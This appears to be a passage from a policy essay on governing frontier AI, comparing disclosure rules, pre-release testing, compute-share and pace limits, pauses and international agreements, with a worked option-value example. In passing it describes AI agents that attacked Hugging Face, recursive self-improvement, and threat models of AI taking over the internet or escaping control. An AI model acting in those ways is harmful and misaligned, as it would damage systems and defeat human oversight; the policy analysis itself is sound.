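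They don't accept the asymmetry premise. They think AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that nobody can yet say whether its benefits outweigh its risks. People who disagree about slowing AI down can therefore still agree about disclosure. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that campaigns for more building, has also looked for rules that people would be unlikely to regret. Its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* after assessing a call from AI company employees for governments to "pace" frontier development.

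Winter and Bullock would start immediately, because recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They would also let governments spend almost unlimited money on the effort, arguing that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the expense.

Their plan's weakness is that companies keep training stronger models in the meantime. A government's ability to regulate is therefore useful only if officials see the danger before it becomes permanent. OpenAI took nearly two months to notice the Medicare breach.

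Disclosure does make stricter rules possible later. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among research, safety and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on such audited reports, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the limit.

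The White House accord is weaker because it is voluntary, and any signatory can undo it by ignoring it. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a committee of each board review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the signatories left open the possibility of making these steps law, and that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

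Testing before release can amount to little more than disclosure, depending on the tester's powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which a federal testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

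Amodei has said that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Justifying that power requires the stronger premise that a released model could do irreversible harm. This premise is best supported for models whose weights a company plans to publish, because the company can't recall them afterward. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand more evidence before a company publishes a model's weights than before it releases a hosted model.

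A test at the point of release comes too late if a model does its damage inside the company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, therefore proposed giving outside evaluators much the same access as employees, so that they could examine the training process as well as the finished model. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators this access, and it has since begun working with them.

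### Limits on pace

Amodei's September essay argued mainly for slowing down, though he did not want to halt training. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the agents that attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group with the same faults might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed outside evaluators first, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments.

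Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He compared learning from weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers could learn so much from current models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is his judgement rather than a measurement, but it directly answers Barnett's claim that a pause would teach very little. It is also plausible, since what people can learn by waiting depends on what they have already built.

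*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next one, and will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh also reports that Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law.

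Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14-day wait. He compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85 when the driver ought to stop. If dangerous capabilities were six model generations away, waiting 14 days per generation would delay them by at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would delay them by 12 to 18 months. By the earlier count of lives, an 84-day delay would break even if it cut extinction risk by about 0.17 percentage points. The short wait could therefore be worthwhile, but it leaves very little time to solve a hard problem.

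The most detailed plan came in August from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter on the subject. Besides a temporary pause, it offers three ways to limit pace:

- **Shares of computing power.** A company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. It would also have to publish the safety research. A company that disguised other work as safety research would then be paying for results that its competitors got free.
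- **Older models for research.** A company could use AI in its own AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A ceiling on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would require it to stay below a limit, such as a 1 percent existential risk per month.

The nine-month rule suits people who are unsure about recursive self-improvement, because it slows research more the faster AI improves. If AI improves very fast, a nine-month-old model is far behind a new one and the rule holds research back a lot. If AI improves slowly, the older model is nearly as good and the rule hardly slows anybody, so sceptics who turn out to be right would give up little.

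The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling would be best if regulators could run it well, because a company could go faster whenever it had good evidence of safety. But a ceiling of 1 percent a month is very high. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would reach about 40 percent after 17 months. The group thinks the United States, acting alone, could reduce the total risk to roughly that level while staying ahead of China, down from 75 percent at full speed. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Such a ceiling is precautionary only if one accepts the group's bleak estimate of the alternative.

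The group is less certain about when to begin. Its members agree on slowing down sharply once companies would rather fire all their software engineers than stop using AI. Their median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some think strong limits today would be clearly good, while others think they would make little difference.

A regulator can raise a limit on pace as evidence arrives, as Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend with their adaptive speed limit. The difficulty is deciding what to limit. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, and expects politicians to adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. Larsen and Dean are more specific, estimating that capping the share of computing power used for capability research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement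 by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to set up something more durable.

### Pauses and bans

A temporary pause is the simplest of these rules to enforce. In the AI Futures Project's version, companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers, so nobody could train a stronger model. Companies could still generate training data beforehand, and their staff could make existing models more efficient.

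Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) replied on December 1 that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious. Lifland wants them then to try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and even then as slowly as they safely can. Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly, while Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. A limit on pace might provide the extra year or two, but not the many years Lifland wants.

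A legislature can set a date for a pause to end, but ending it may be dangerous. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. The AI Futures Project warns that if companies keep acquiring chips that a long international agreement bars them from using for research, the agreement's collapse would release all that computing power at once. AI could then improve faster than it would have without the agreement. A long pause therefore needs a plan for restarting gradually.

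The forest model showed that option value doesn't support a permanent ban, and the detailed proposals closest to one are not permanent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while people keep using today's safe applications. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.

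This ranking favours rules that are cheap and easy to lift, but those rules may not prevent anything. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely within two years has good reason to start with the stricter rules further down the table. Someone who thinks the danger is credible but remote can start with disclosure and testing, provided the stricter rules are ready for use.

### If rivals carry on

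Winter and Bullock doubt that restraint in democracies would reduce the long-term risk, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research. In the forest model, this means a neighbour may burn the trees while the owner waits to learn what they are worth.

The worked example can include this. Waiting a year was worthwhile if the study's chance of catching a bad project, *d*, was above 0.18. Suppose there is a probability *s* that a rival takes the same step during the year, with the same disastrous result if the technology is bad. Waiting is then worthwhile only if

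(1 − *s*) × *d* > 0.18.

If *s* is 50 percent, the study is worth the wait only if it catches a bad project at least 36 percent of the time. If *s* is above 82 percent, even a perfect study isn't worth it.

The objection depends on how soon a rival would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take longer to catch up, about a year, if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. It also thinks that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies. If so, racing ahead could give China each advance almost immediately, and slowing down while improving security might leave America further ahead at the stage that matters most.

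Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is its AI computing power, which is about nine times China's. As AI does more of the research, its pace depends more on computing power, so a country with far more of it can slow down and still recover. The argument would be weaker if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed.

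These replies support a delay of about a year, but a longer one needs other countries to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to certify each country's rules for frontier AI, modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. That threat would work only until they could make comparable chips themselves.

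Rivalry is therefore a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but a very weak one to disclosure, which hardly slows anyone. It also favours rules that a government can lift quickly. The AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them, which a permanent ban in one country would rule out. But the objection often assumes that the main danger is coming second, and if the danger is losing control of the system, the country that builds it first is in danger too.

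### Keeping the number of vetoes small

Rules for frontier AI could create a vetocracy of their own if a company needed separate approvals from a federal agency, several states and a court before training a model. Most of the 2026 proposals would not do this. The White House accord and the framework with the testing deadline give nobody outside the companies the power to stop a model. Under the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling, the government would act on a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, so one hostile assessor could not block a company.

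Political abuse is a more immediate worry than the number of vetoes. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a fixed share of computing power applies to every company equally. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their plan. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries against a domestic company over its position in contract talks.

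Several design features would help to keep the exception from becoming a general means of obstruction:

- One federal body makes the decision, and states can't add further approvals. Winter and Bullock think Congress should override state rules only when it passes federal ones to replace them.
- Outsiders can submit evidence, but they can't stop a model by suing over gaps in a report.
- The law specifies in advance which test results or capabilities bring stricter rules into force.
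- The body has a deadline.
- A pause or a limit on pace expires unless the legislature renews it.

The deadline is the hardest of these to get right, because the law has to specify what happens when the body misses it. If the company may then go ahead, an understaffed body will let everything through, as the Institute for Security and Technology warns. If the company has to wait, a slow body can block a model just by not deciding. One compromise would be to let the company go ahead after a missed deadline only if its model is no more capable than those the body has already tested.

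Expiry dates also create a risk that Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, will fail to renew a limit just when it has become necessary. They suit a pause better than a reporting duty, because a pause restricts much more.

It also matters who the single decision-maker is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes growing interest in a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. Such a body might be quicker than a government agency, but the companies it supervised might have too much influence over it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. Even if his concern is sincere, a leading company benefits from a slowdown that keeps its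 rivals behind it. OpenAI accepts in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, and that the decision should go through democratic processes.
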